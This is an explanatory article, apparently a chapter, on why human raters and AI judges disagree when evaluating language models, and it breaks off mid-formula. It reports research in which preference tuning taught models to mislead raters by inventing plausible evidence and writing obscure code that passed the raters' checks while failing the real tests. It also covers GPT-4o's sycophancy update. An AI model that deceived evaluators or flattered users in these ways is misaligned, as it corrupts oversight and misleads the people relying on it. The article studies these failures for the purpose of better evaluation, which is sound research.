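A judge can favour answers that another model wrote. Developers often train a new model on answers from an older one. If they then use the older model as the judge, it may prefer the new model's answers because they resemble its own. Researchers call this preference leakage. It can also happen when the judge is a later version of the model that generated the training data, or another model from the same family.

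Suppose a team trains model A on GPT-4o's answers and model B on Claude's, and people like the two models equally. If GPT-4o and Claude are the judges and each favours its own style by six points, GPT-4o will give A a win rate of 56% and Claude will give it 44%. The team would reach opposite conclusions about which training data was better, depending on the judge, and neither would match people's preferences. Hiding the models' names would make no difference, because the judges are favouring a style.

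Chen, Wang and colleagues found that training two different models on the same data tended to reduce self-preference in both, probably because their answers became more alike and each judge had a less distinctive style to favour. The same process causes preference leakage when only one of the two competing models learns from the judge's answers and so comes to resemble the judge.

The judge can also influence training by choosing between answers instead of writing them, as AlpacaFarm's simulated raters did. The model learned the judge's preferences rather than its writing style, but the evaluation had the same flaw.

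Preference leakage is harder to notice than ordinary self-preference because the judge and the tuned model have different names and may come from different companies. Chen, Wang and colleagues tried to avoid it by choosing their panel from different model families than the models they tested. That is sensible, but models from different families may still have learned from the same AI-generated text, so researchers need to check where the training data came from as well as who made the judge.

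## When are the human raters wrong, and when can both verdicts stand?

Researchers who measure an AI judge's bias towards length, style or its own answers usually treat human verdicts as the standard. But people miss errors too, and changing a judge to match those mistakes makes it worse. Finding these mistakes requires a gold label, a verdict that depends on neither the judge nor the rater, such as whether a program passes its tests. Many disagreements have no gold label because the judge and the rater apply different criteria for a good answer.

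### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether preference tuning makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (automatic checks of its output).

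They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on rewards that imitated human approval. For the reading questions, they built one reward model from people's ratings of similar arguments and another from Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, people had checked programs similarly, with 2.4 simple tests on average.

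People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table's last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

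| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness hardly improved. In the first, raters would have done better by tossing a coin.

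The raters checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But training had changed the answers. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model defended one answer throughout and invented more plausible evidence for it. In one programming problem, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original's. It still passed every test the raters wrote, and its tangled code made the fault hard to find by reading.

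These raters judged one answer at a time, but we can estimate how often the trained model would have beaten the original in a pairwise comparison if we assume that raters prefer an answer they would approve to one they would reject, and otherwise call a tie. Counting each tie as half a win, the trained model's win rate would be 50% plus half the rise in approval, or between 53% and 57%. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's at a similar rate (58%). DPO's lead may well have been real, but a lead of that size in human votes doesn't show that a model has become more accurate.

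The results also show that agreement with people can be a misleading measure of a judge. A judge that was always right would have matched the raters on 69% of the original model's programs but only 54% of the trained model's, so a researcher might conclude that the judge had got worse. Across the programs, the raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with passing the two easiest tests (0.59) than with passing all the tests (0.49). Choosing a judge by its agreement with people would therefore have favoured one that checked only the two easiest tests over one that checked them all.

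When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The experiment compared people's verdicts with gold labels rather than with an AI judge's verdicts, so it can't show whether a judge would have noticed the mistakes. Raters with more time might have caught more of them.

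### Confident mistakes

A confident tone can hide an error even in a short answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer with either authority or caution. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each error type.

The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own checks are a weaker gold label than a unit test because the researchers already suspected that tone would matter.

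In a separate experiment, one group of crowd workers marked errors and another rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Asking raters specifically about facts helps only partly. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers written for a different prompt. Raters marked these as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor first impression probably influenced their other judgments.

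Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found a case in which people and an AI judge may have made the same mistake. They trained open models to imitate ChatGPT, using its conversations, then asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the training did not improve the original models' scores on tests of knowledge and coding, and some scores fell. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the content completely wrong.

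GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers'. A researcher who checked the AI judge against people would have found nothing amiss.

The 70% includes ties, so it is not a win rate. If ties count as half a win, the win rate could be anywhere from 35% to 70%. Gudibande and colleagues also removed coding prompts from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't check them reliably, so the ratings and the tests measured partly different things. On everyday prompts, the imitation model may really have been nearly as good. The evidence is strong that the ratings were a poor measure of knowledge, but weaker that most of them were mistaken.

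### Answers that please

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated what people and AI judges reward in real Arena conversations. They had GPT-4 Turbo label about 5,200 pairs of answers for 29 properties, such as politeness, length and factual errors. They then used a regression to estimate how often an answer would win if it were better on one property and equal on all the others.

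| The answer has fewer | Chance of winning with people | Chance of winning with GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

People seem to care less about errors than GPT-4 Turbo does, but the comparison favours GPT-4 Turbo because it also identified the errors, and it could hardly penalise one it had missed. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it found, so the labels were mostly correct. Random human votes would also pull the first column towards 50%.

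Randomness can't explain why people's order of priorities differed from GPT-4 Turbo's. When a user expressed an opinion, people most favored responses that supported it, while GPT-4 Turbo most favored responses without severe errors. When a user's message contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4 Turbo most favored responses that corrected it, while people cared little about correction.

People also disliked answers that admitted a limit. This is reasonable if the other answer solves the user's problem, but not if the other answer is made up. A model that is trained on such votes could learn to guess when it should say it doesn't know.

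Telling a model to suit human tastes did little to raise its win rate. On 80 AlpacaEval prompts, Li and colleagues instructed four models to emphasise the three properties people liked best, and two of the researchers judged the results. No model's win rate rose by more than 4 points.

Training on users' reactions can have a much larger effect. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

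The problem had got through OpenAI's reviews. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* reports that the company's offline evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release.

The users who liked the GPT-4o update may have been right about the answers in front of them. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A single flattering reply may be pleasant, but a model that always agrees is a poor adviser, and neither a human rater nor an AI judge can detect that pattern from one pair of answers.

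In the same month, Arena criticised Meta over an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta had customised this version to optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, added the publicly available version to the site and changed its rules for model providers. The votes may have recorded visitors' preferences accurately, but they were for a different model from the one people could download. A high rank for a model tuned to win votes is also weak evidence that it is better in other ways.

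### Adding facts to the votes

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched an optional version of its ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. It takes a random sample of battles and extracts each claim that someone could check on the web. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), a claim is factual if credible online sources support it. AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena averages these probabilities for each answer. If the averages are $\bar{p}_A$ and $\bar{p}_B$, answer A receives a fractional win of

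$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B)/T}}$$

The constant *T* controls how much a given difference in accuracy counts. Arena then looks for the model strengths that best fit both the votes and these factual results, by minimising

$$(1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

plus a small technical term. Each *L* measures how badly the strengths fit one kind of result, and *w* is the weight on facts, normally 25%. If only one answer contains checkable claims, it ties when they are true overall and loses when they are false. A model that says nothing checkable therefore can't lose on facts, though it will probably lose votes.

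In ordinary text battles, Arena found an average of five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were spread at random, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 50%). The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster, but voters must often be choosing between answers that contain mistakes.

Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual. As the weight on facts increased, OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models rose or held steady, Anthropic's and Google's fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. A team comparing a Claude model with a GPT model could therefore pick a different winner by votes than by factual accuracy.

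A low correlation across models doesn't prove that voters made mistakes in particular battles. The factual score is an average, so an answer with two true claims beats one with nine true claims and one false one, though a voter could sensibly prefer the longer answer. A wrong date mentioned in passing also counts as much as a wrong answer to the user's question. AI agents check the claims, so the score is a less independent gold label than a unit test, although Arena calibrated the agents against verified annotations.

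Still, Arena has a good reason to make the adjustment, because people increasingly ask models about subjects they don't know well, and voters can't penalise errors they don't recognise.

### Correction or persuasion?

An AI judge might help raters notice errors by explaining its verdict. In a simple test of this, the 2023 MT-Bench study showed raters GPT-4's reasons when their vote differed from GPT-4's. Raters could then call GPT-4's judgment wrong, call it reasonable but keep their vote, or call it reasonable and change their vote.

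Zheng and colleagues report that raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. They rejected its judgment in 25% of cases, and in the other 41% they found it reasonable but still disagreed. If the website showed GPT-4's reasons after every mismatch, including ties, changing the votes in the 34% would have raised agreement on the first part of the questions from 66% to about 78%.

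Some of the changed votes were probably corrections. In one example, the user wanted headlines about bio-energy that dealt with its ethical dilemmas. One set never mentioned ethics, which a rater could confirm in seconds after reading GPT-4's comment about the omission.

Other reasons were less reliable. GPT-4 reached opposite verdicts on Japanese business etiquette when the order of the answers changed, and it cited greater detail both times. A rater who accepted such reasons could have favored either answer, depending on which order GPT-4 had seen. Wen and colleagues' results also show that a fluent argument can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

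The MT-Bench test can't show whether GPT-4 corrected raters or merely persuaded them, because they saw only GPT-4's own reasons, and only when these opposed their vote. Showing some raters an equally fluent argument against GPT-4's verdict would have helped distinguish the two. If those raters had changed their votes just as often, the quality of GPT-4's judgment would have had little to do with the changes.

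The 41% who found GPT-4's verdict reasonable and kept their own suggest that many disagreements involve no mistake at all.

### Raters who want different things

People often disagree with each other for the same reasons they disagree with AI judges. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two sets of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, leaving out cases where the differences were only slight.

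The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer is | 10% | 10% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |
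| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and a user's choice between them depends mostly on how much they want to read.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The causes in the table support this, although the three researchers who labelled them agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The last row doesn't measure how often people make mistakes, because when every rater misses the same false claim, they all agree and the pair never enters the sample. So the errors that Wen and colleagues measured could be common even where raters seldom disagree.

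An ideal judge would call more ties when people are divided, but GPT-4-style judging prompts don't produce this behaviour. With the Arena-Hard prompt, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of the pairs on which raters agreed. For HelpSteer2, the rates were 57.3% and 64.6%, a small difference in the right direction.

This matters for alignment experiments because people disagree about refusals. When raters disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request, the AI judge preferred the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Zhang and colleagues also examined the 50 prompts likely to be most divisive in WildBench, an AI-judged benchmark. Twenty-one of them involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favoured complying every time. Responses that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous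 request lost in five cases out of six.

Suppose a team trains a model to refuse borderline requests, and half of people approve. On those prompts, the model will have a win rate near 50% with human raters and near 0% with an AI judge that consistently prefers compliance. If those prompts make up a tenth of the test, they will lower the model's overall win rate with the judge by about 5 points relative to its win rate with people. The judge has made no factual mistake on any of these prompts, and at least half of people would agree with each of its verdicts.

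### Experts and criteria

Expert raters know more, but they don't always agree with each other either. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model trained to write research plans. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared its plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

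The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They were unanimous on only 33 goals, of which the trained model won 31. If three people had each chosen its plan with 70% probability, regardless of the goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37. Tied scores may have lowered the actual number, but the experts agreed much more about which model was better overall than about which plan was better for a particular goal.

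The experts and the AI graders also marked each plan against a rubric, a list of requirements for the goal. The experts usually accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The AI graders had to check each relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines, including whether it was specific and well justified, and fail the item if they found a single violation. A plan that mentioned a control experiment in one vague sentence could therefore pass that item with an expert and fail it with an AI grader, even though both had read the plan correctly.

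A grader's strictness depends partly on its instructions. Goel and colleagues found that smaller AI graders were too lenient until they were told to list a plan's weaknesses first. A stricter standard lowers both models' scores but doesn't necessarily change which model wins. In this study, the experts and the AI graders both found that training had improved the plans, even though the kappa between the AI graders' majority verdict and the experts' consensus was only 0.297.

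The weight a rater gives to each criterion can change the winner. The experts compared the plans on five criteria as well as overall.

| Criterion | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Suppose one plan scores 9 for soundness and 5 for feasibility, and another scores 7 and 8. A rater who gives soundness 70% of the weight prefers the first plan, by 7.8 to 7.3. A rater who weights the two equally prefers the second, by 7.5 to 7.0. The raters agree on every score but choose different plans. Both might be right if the first is a senior researcher with a large budget and the second is a student with one computer.

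But different criteria don't explain every disagreement. During training, a copy of the original model graded the plans, and its scores for cost and effort kept improving. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader, gave the plans worse and worse scores on both. The experts also found the trained model's plans less feasible, so the weaker grader was probably mistaken.

Raters' roles may matter as much as their expertise. Zheng and colleagues judged some of the MT-Bench answers themselves. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with them 92% of the time on the first part of each question, compared with 85% for the raters they recruited. On the second part, the gap was only three points. Zheng and colleagues may have judged more carefully than the recruited raters, but they had also written the questions and GPT-4's instructions, so they and GPT-4 may have shared the same criteria.

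### How human disagreement limits a judge

If people disagree, no judge can match all of them. Suppose there are no ties and a share *p* of raters prefers answer A to a given prompt. Two random raters agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1 - p)^2$$

The best possible judge always picks the majority's choice. If a fraction *p* of raters prefer one option, this judge matches a random rater with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. If raters split 80 to 20, two random raters agree 68% of the time, while the judge matches a random rater 80% of the time.

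Prompts differ in how evenly they divide people, but the average agreement between two raters still sets limits. If that average is *h*, the best judge's average agreement with a rater lies between

$$h \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2h - 1}}{2}$$

It is at the lower end if raters are unanimous on some prompts and evenly split on the rest, and at the upper end if every prompt divides them equally.

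Two human raters agreed on 81% of verdicts in the first part of MT-Bench, so the best possible judge would have matched a person between 81% and 89% of the time. GPT-4 matched people 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The published ceiling is slightly higher, at 90%, probably because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority. In the DPO study, two human raters agreed on 65% of comparisons between DPO and PPO, which puts the ceiling between 65% and 77%, and GPT-4 reached 70% with the simple prompt.

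A judge could exceed these limits only if it had information about the individual rater, such as whether they like short answers. A judge that reaches the limits isn't necessarily accurate, since it may have learned to repeat the majority's mistakes.

An AI judge that agrees with people as often as possible can still report a misleading win rate. Suppose that on every prompt, 60% of people prefer model A's thorough answers and 40% prefer model B's brief ones. That judge would always pick A, giving it a win rate of 100%, whereas A's win rate with people is 60%. To reproduce the 60%, the judge would have to report how people are likely to split instead of naming a winner.

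Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to do this by predicting a range of likely ratings for each answer instead of a single score. They tested whether the models could distinguish pairs of answers that sharply divided people from pairs on which people agreed. On their measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The best new ones scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, so they could detect some of the disagreement but missed much of it.

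## How can one find out which side is wrong?

A gap between a human win rate and an AI judge's win rate can come from the way researchers counted ties, a faulty judge, mistaken raters or a difference in taste. Any of these can produce a gap of the same size, so researchers have to examine individual verdicts to tell the causes apart. Checks that need only existing verdicts are a sensible place to start, because they may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

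### Checks on the existing verdicts

The easiest check is to recompute both win rates on the same pairs of answers, with the same tie rule. The safest rule is to count each tie as half a win. Dropping ties can leave the two win rates covering different pairs, since people and the judge may call ties on different pairs. If the gap disappears, it came from the counting, and neither side needs correcting. When people and the judge saw different prompts, as they did for Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, this check is impossible until one side judges answers to the other's prompts.

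If a gap remains, the paired test shows whether the disagreements are lopsided. If they split about evenly, chance may explain the gap, and the remedy is to collect more pairs. If they are clearly lopsided, at least one side is systematically favouring a model. The test can't identify which side, because swapping the labels "human" and "judge" would give a *z* of the same size.

Researchers can then count the disagreements by length, formatting, language, task and model family. If most of the judge's extra votes for model A come from pairs in which A's answer is at least twice as long, length is a likely cause. If they come from mathematics, the judge may be unable to solve the problems, or the raters may not be checking the working. Disagreements concentrated in one language could reflect the judge's weakness in that language or the taste of the only person who rated it. Disagreements concentrated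 in pairs that include the judge's own model family suggest self-preference, though that family's answers may really be better.

Sorting can also produce false leads. If researchers examine 20 independent groups in which nothing is wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look lopsided at the usual 5% level. They can reduce this risk by looking for patterns in half of the data and testing them in the other half.

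### Asking both sides again

Swapping the order of the answers requires new verdicts, but AI verdicts are cheap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that all nine AI judges tested on pairwise comparisons leaned towards the first answer even though the prompt warned them against it. If swapping closes the gap between the AI judge and the human raters, the order caused it. If the order was already random, position bias is an unlikely cause, and the swap mainly identifies unreliable verdicts. Human raters also need to see the answers in random order.

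To test whether a feature such as length causes the gap, researchers can edit that feature, keep the content fixed, and show the result to both AI judges and human raters. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) did this with an AI judge only. They took 500 pairs of answers to reasoning questions and added three copies of the question and answer to the end of one answer in each pair, because some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat themselves. The judge, OpenAI's o3, chose answer A 65% of the time before the edit, 29% when A contained the repetition, and 81% when B did.

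The repetition affected the judge's verdicts when both answers were right or both were wrong, but had no clear effect when only one was right. Remeli and Hardt didn't show the edited answers to people, who would probably dislike the repetition too. The experiment therefore identifies a cause of the judge's verdicts but doesn't show that they were mistaken.

The result is easier to interpret with verdicts from both the AI judge and human raters. If an edit changes the judge's verdicts more than the raters', the judge gives the edited feature more weight than they do. If it changes the raters' verdicts more, and the added text contributes nothing, the raters are probably the ones being misled. If it changes both equally, the disagreement has another cause.

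### Questions with known answers

None of these checks establishes which answer is better. To find out, researchers can add pairs with gold labels to the comparisons, without telling the raters which pairs they are. If the judge makes many more mistakes than people on these pairs, and its mistakes favour the model it overrates elsewhere, judge error probably explains the disagreement. The reverse pattern suggests human error.

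Gold labels can also test whole rankings. Remeli and Hardt took questions from five benchmarks and removed the answer options from the multiple-choice ones, so models had to write out their answers. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, compared pairs of answers without access to the correct ones and chose the answer it considered more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt converted these choices into a Bradley–Terry ranking and compared it with the models' ranking by accuracy.

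| Benchmark | Models | Pairs of models in the wrong order | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 12 | 6.0% | 0.88 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 7.4% | 0.85 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 13 | 7.7% | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 8.9% | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 20.0% | 0.60 |

The SimpleQA result is the weakest, but the judge could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself. When asked to mark each answer right or wrong instead of comparing answers, it put 38.2% of the model pairs in the wrong order. Correcting for style and the judge's preference for its own company's models changed the rankings only slightly.

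These results are much better than those of Feuer and colleagues, whose judge's scores only loosely matched results on tests with known answers. The two experiments used the judge differently. Remeli and Hardt told their judge to look for correctness and compared its ranking with the models' accuracy on the same questions. They also dropped models until no two were within one percentage point in accuracy, which made the rest easier to rank. Feuer and colleagues' judge compared only leading models, on open-ended prompts separate from those tests.

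A judge that does well on gold labels may therefore still be wrong about tone, or about which of two correct explanations is more useful. Remeli and Hardt also didn't test models optimized to win comparisons, as preference-tuned models are. They used no human voters, so their study can't show whether people would have ranked the models more accurately.

### Why a second AI judge is weak evidence

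Neither the judge's verdicts nor the raters' can show on their own which side is wrong. If researchers score the judge by its agreement with raters, they count the raters' mistakes against it. Adding votes from similar raters averages out random errors but not shared ones. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, 90% of the raters made more mistakes after the model's training, so a majority vote would not have solved the problem. Showing raters the judge's reasons doesn't help either, because a fluent explanation can persuade them whether or not it is right.

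A judge from another company may look like a neutral referee, but it often makes the same mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, where the better answer is known. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides as much statistical information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44), or about two. With the same correlation, a second judge raises the total from 1 to only 1.39, and no number of judges can raise it above 2.3.

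The panel's majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached 99.5%. In three other tests, which involved reasoning about short texts, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. In one of these tests, the nine judges were wrong in 9.1% of the cases where they all agreed. That figure may overstate their errors, because the label counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the questions were ambiguous.

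Hossain, Yousefi and Lim reported a similar problem in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026). Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

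Some of this overlap could come from wrong gold labels. When a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake. Suppose each judge is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and 4% of the labels are wrong. The judges will appear to be about 91% accurate, with errors correlated at about 0.4. This matters because Hossain and colleagues used the second version of RewardBench, in which AI models helped set some of the labels. Kohli avoided that version because GPT-4o and Claude would have been scored against labels that their own model families had helped create.

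Still, correlated errors can lead to false conclusions. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs and counted the ten judges' votes on them. In 28% of these samples, the result was statistically significant when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, but not when they counted each pair once. Researchers who use a panel should therefore base the paired test on the number of pairs.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that combining more judges moved the scores towards what the judges had in common, rather than towards human scores. The raters may therefore be right even when several judges agree.

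### Blind adjudication

The most expensive check is to have experts re-examine a random sample of the disagreements. The sample has to be random because researchers often remember the most extreme examples. The experts shouldn't know which models wrote the answers or which answer each side chose. They also need enough time and access to sources, since haste may have caused the original error. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. Raters who had three minutes and read a trained model's argument were often wrong, though time wasn't the only difference, since the people who determined the correct answers hadn't read that argument.

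Checking only the votes raters were unsure about would miss important errors. After training on the reading task, more of the raters' mistaken approvals came with 100% confidence.

Experts should also be able to say that both answers are defensible. Otherwise, a difference in taste will look like a mistake by one side. At least two experts should judge each pair independently, because frequent disagreement between them suggests that the pair has no clear winner.

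Suppose people and an AI judge compare models A and B on the same 1,000 pairs of responses, with no ties. Both choose A on 360 pairs and B on 340. On the 300 pairs where they disagree, people choose A 90 times and the judge chooses A 210 times. A's win rate is therefore 45% with people and 57% with the judge. A split this uneven in the disagreements is very unlikely to be due to chance (*z* = 6.9).

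The researchers give experts a random 100 of the disagreements, 30 from the 90 and 70 from the 210. If the experts side with the human 80% of the time in both groups, A deserves 24 of the 30 pairs and 14 of the 70, or 38 in total. Each sampled pair represents three disagreements, so A deserves 114 of the 300. Adding the 360 pairs that the human and the AI judge both gave to A makes its win rate 47.4%. The table shows this result and four others, with defensible pairs counted as half a win.

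| What the experts find in 100 disagreements | A's estimated win rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The human is right in 80, the judge in 20 | 47.4% | Mainly judge failure |
| The judge is right in 80, the human in 20 | 54.6% | Mainly human error |
| Each side is right in 50 | 51.0% | Both make mistakes, and the winner is unclear |
| Both answers are defensible in 60, and each side is right in 20 | 51.0% | Mainly differing criteria |
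| B is better in 80, whichever side chose it | 42.0% | Both sides overrate A |

In the first four rows, the experts' findings are the same in both groups. A closer split would be harder to interpret. If each side were equally likely to be right, 100 cases would quite often produce a split as uneven as 55 to 45, but rarely one more uneven than 60 to 40.

The third and fourth rows have the same win rate but different causes, so experts need the option of calling both answers defensible. In the last row, the experts side with the human in 62 cases and with the judge in 38. A simple count of who was right would make the judge look moderately unreliable and hide that people also overrated A.

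Even a clear finding about the judge may not show which model is better. In the first row, the judge has clearly failed, but the evidence that B is better in general is weak. Sampling the disagreements adds a standard error of about one point, so B is probably ahead on these 1,000 pairs. But the choice of prompts adds a further 1.6 points, so a different set of prompts could easily give another result.

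The estimates also assume that both sides are right whenever they agree. If 10% of the 360 pairs they both gave to A should have gone to B, A's win rate in the second row falls from 54.6% to 51.0%. Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models impressed both crowd workers and GPT-4, which shows that the two sides can both be wrong. Experts should therefore check some of the agreements too.

### Four published cases

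In the DPO study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, while GPT-4 with the simple prompt slightly preferred PPO's. Judge failure is the most likely explanation, because ties were rare, the disagreements mostly went in one direction, and GPT-4 was asked essentially the same question as the volunteers. But GPT-4's preference was so slight that the change of winner could be due to sampling.

Experts could provide the missing evidence by judging every disagreement blind, since GPT-4 disagreed with only about 82 of the human judgments and the texts were short. They might find that both summaries were often defensible, which would suggest that GPT-4 and the human raters used different criteria. Researchers could also shorten PPO's summaries without removing any important points and have both sides judge them again.

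When comparing Aya with Aya Safe, GPT-4 chose Aya outright much more often than people did. Most of this gap disappears when each tie counts as half a win, so GPT-4 and people differed mainly in how often they called a tie. Ties don't fully explain the low agreement in Hindi. To find the other causes, researchers would need the individual verdicts and a second annotator for the Hindi prompts.

In the QLoRA study, people ranked Guanaco-7B third of eight chatbots and GPT-4 ranked it last, and it is still unclear which side was wrong. GPT-4 also rated the model low on a larger set of prompts, and human votes on that set would show whether people's preference is as consistent. If it is, gold-labelled questions and adjudication could help to separate human error from a preference that GPT-4's ratings don't reflect.

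Wen and colleagues found that preference tuning made people approve more of a model's answers while correctness hardly improved. The raters made mistakes, since the gold labels show that many of the answers they approved were wrong. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the experiment, so a few careless raters can't explain the result. The evidence lacks verdicts on the same answers from an AI judge without access to the gold labels and from raters with more time.

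## How should a win rate be corrected and reported when the two disagree?

Researchers who know why people and an AI judge disagree still have to publish a win rate. Reporting the judge's figure with an ordinary margin of error isn't enough, because that margin covers only sampling error. Kargi and Salinas (2026) give an example from the Arena-Hard leaderboard in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. Gemini 2.5's win rate was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, but the published margins were only 2 and 2.5 points.

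Even a judge that agrees closely with people can give a misleading figure. Arawjo (2026) simulated experiments with biased judges and no real difference between the systems in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. On rating scales, standard tests of the judge's scores produced the most false alarms when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge has little random error to mask its bias, so the bias shows up as a statistically significant difference. With win-or-lose verdicts, false alarms became rarer as kappa rose, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce them about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

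### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A better approach is to have people judge a small random sample of the pairs and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Score each pair 1 if A wins, 0 if B wins and 0.5 for a tie. People and the judge both score *n* pairs, and the judge alone scores *N* more. The corrected win rate is

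$$\hat{w} = \bar{H}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_N - \bar{J}_n)$$

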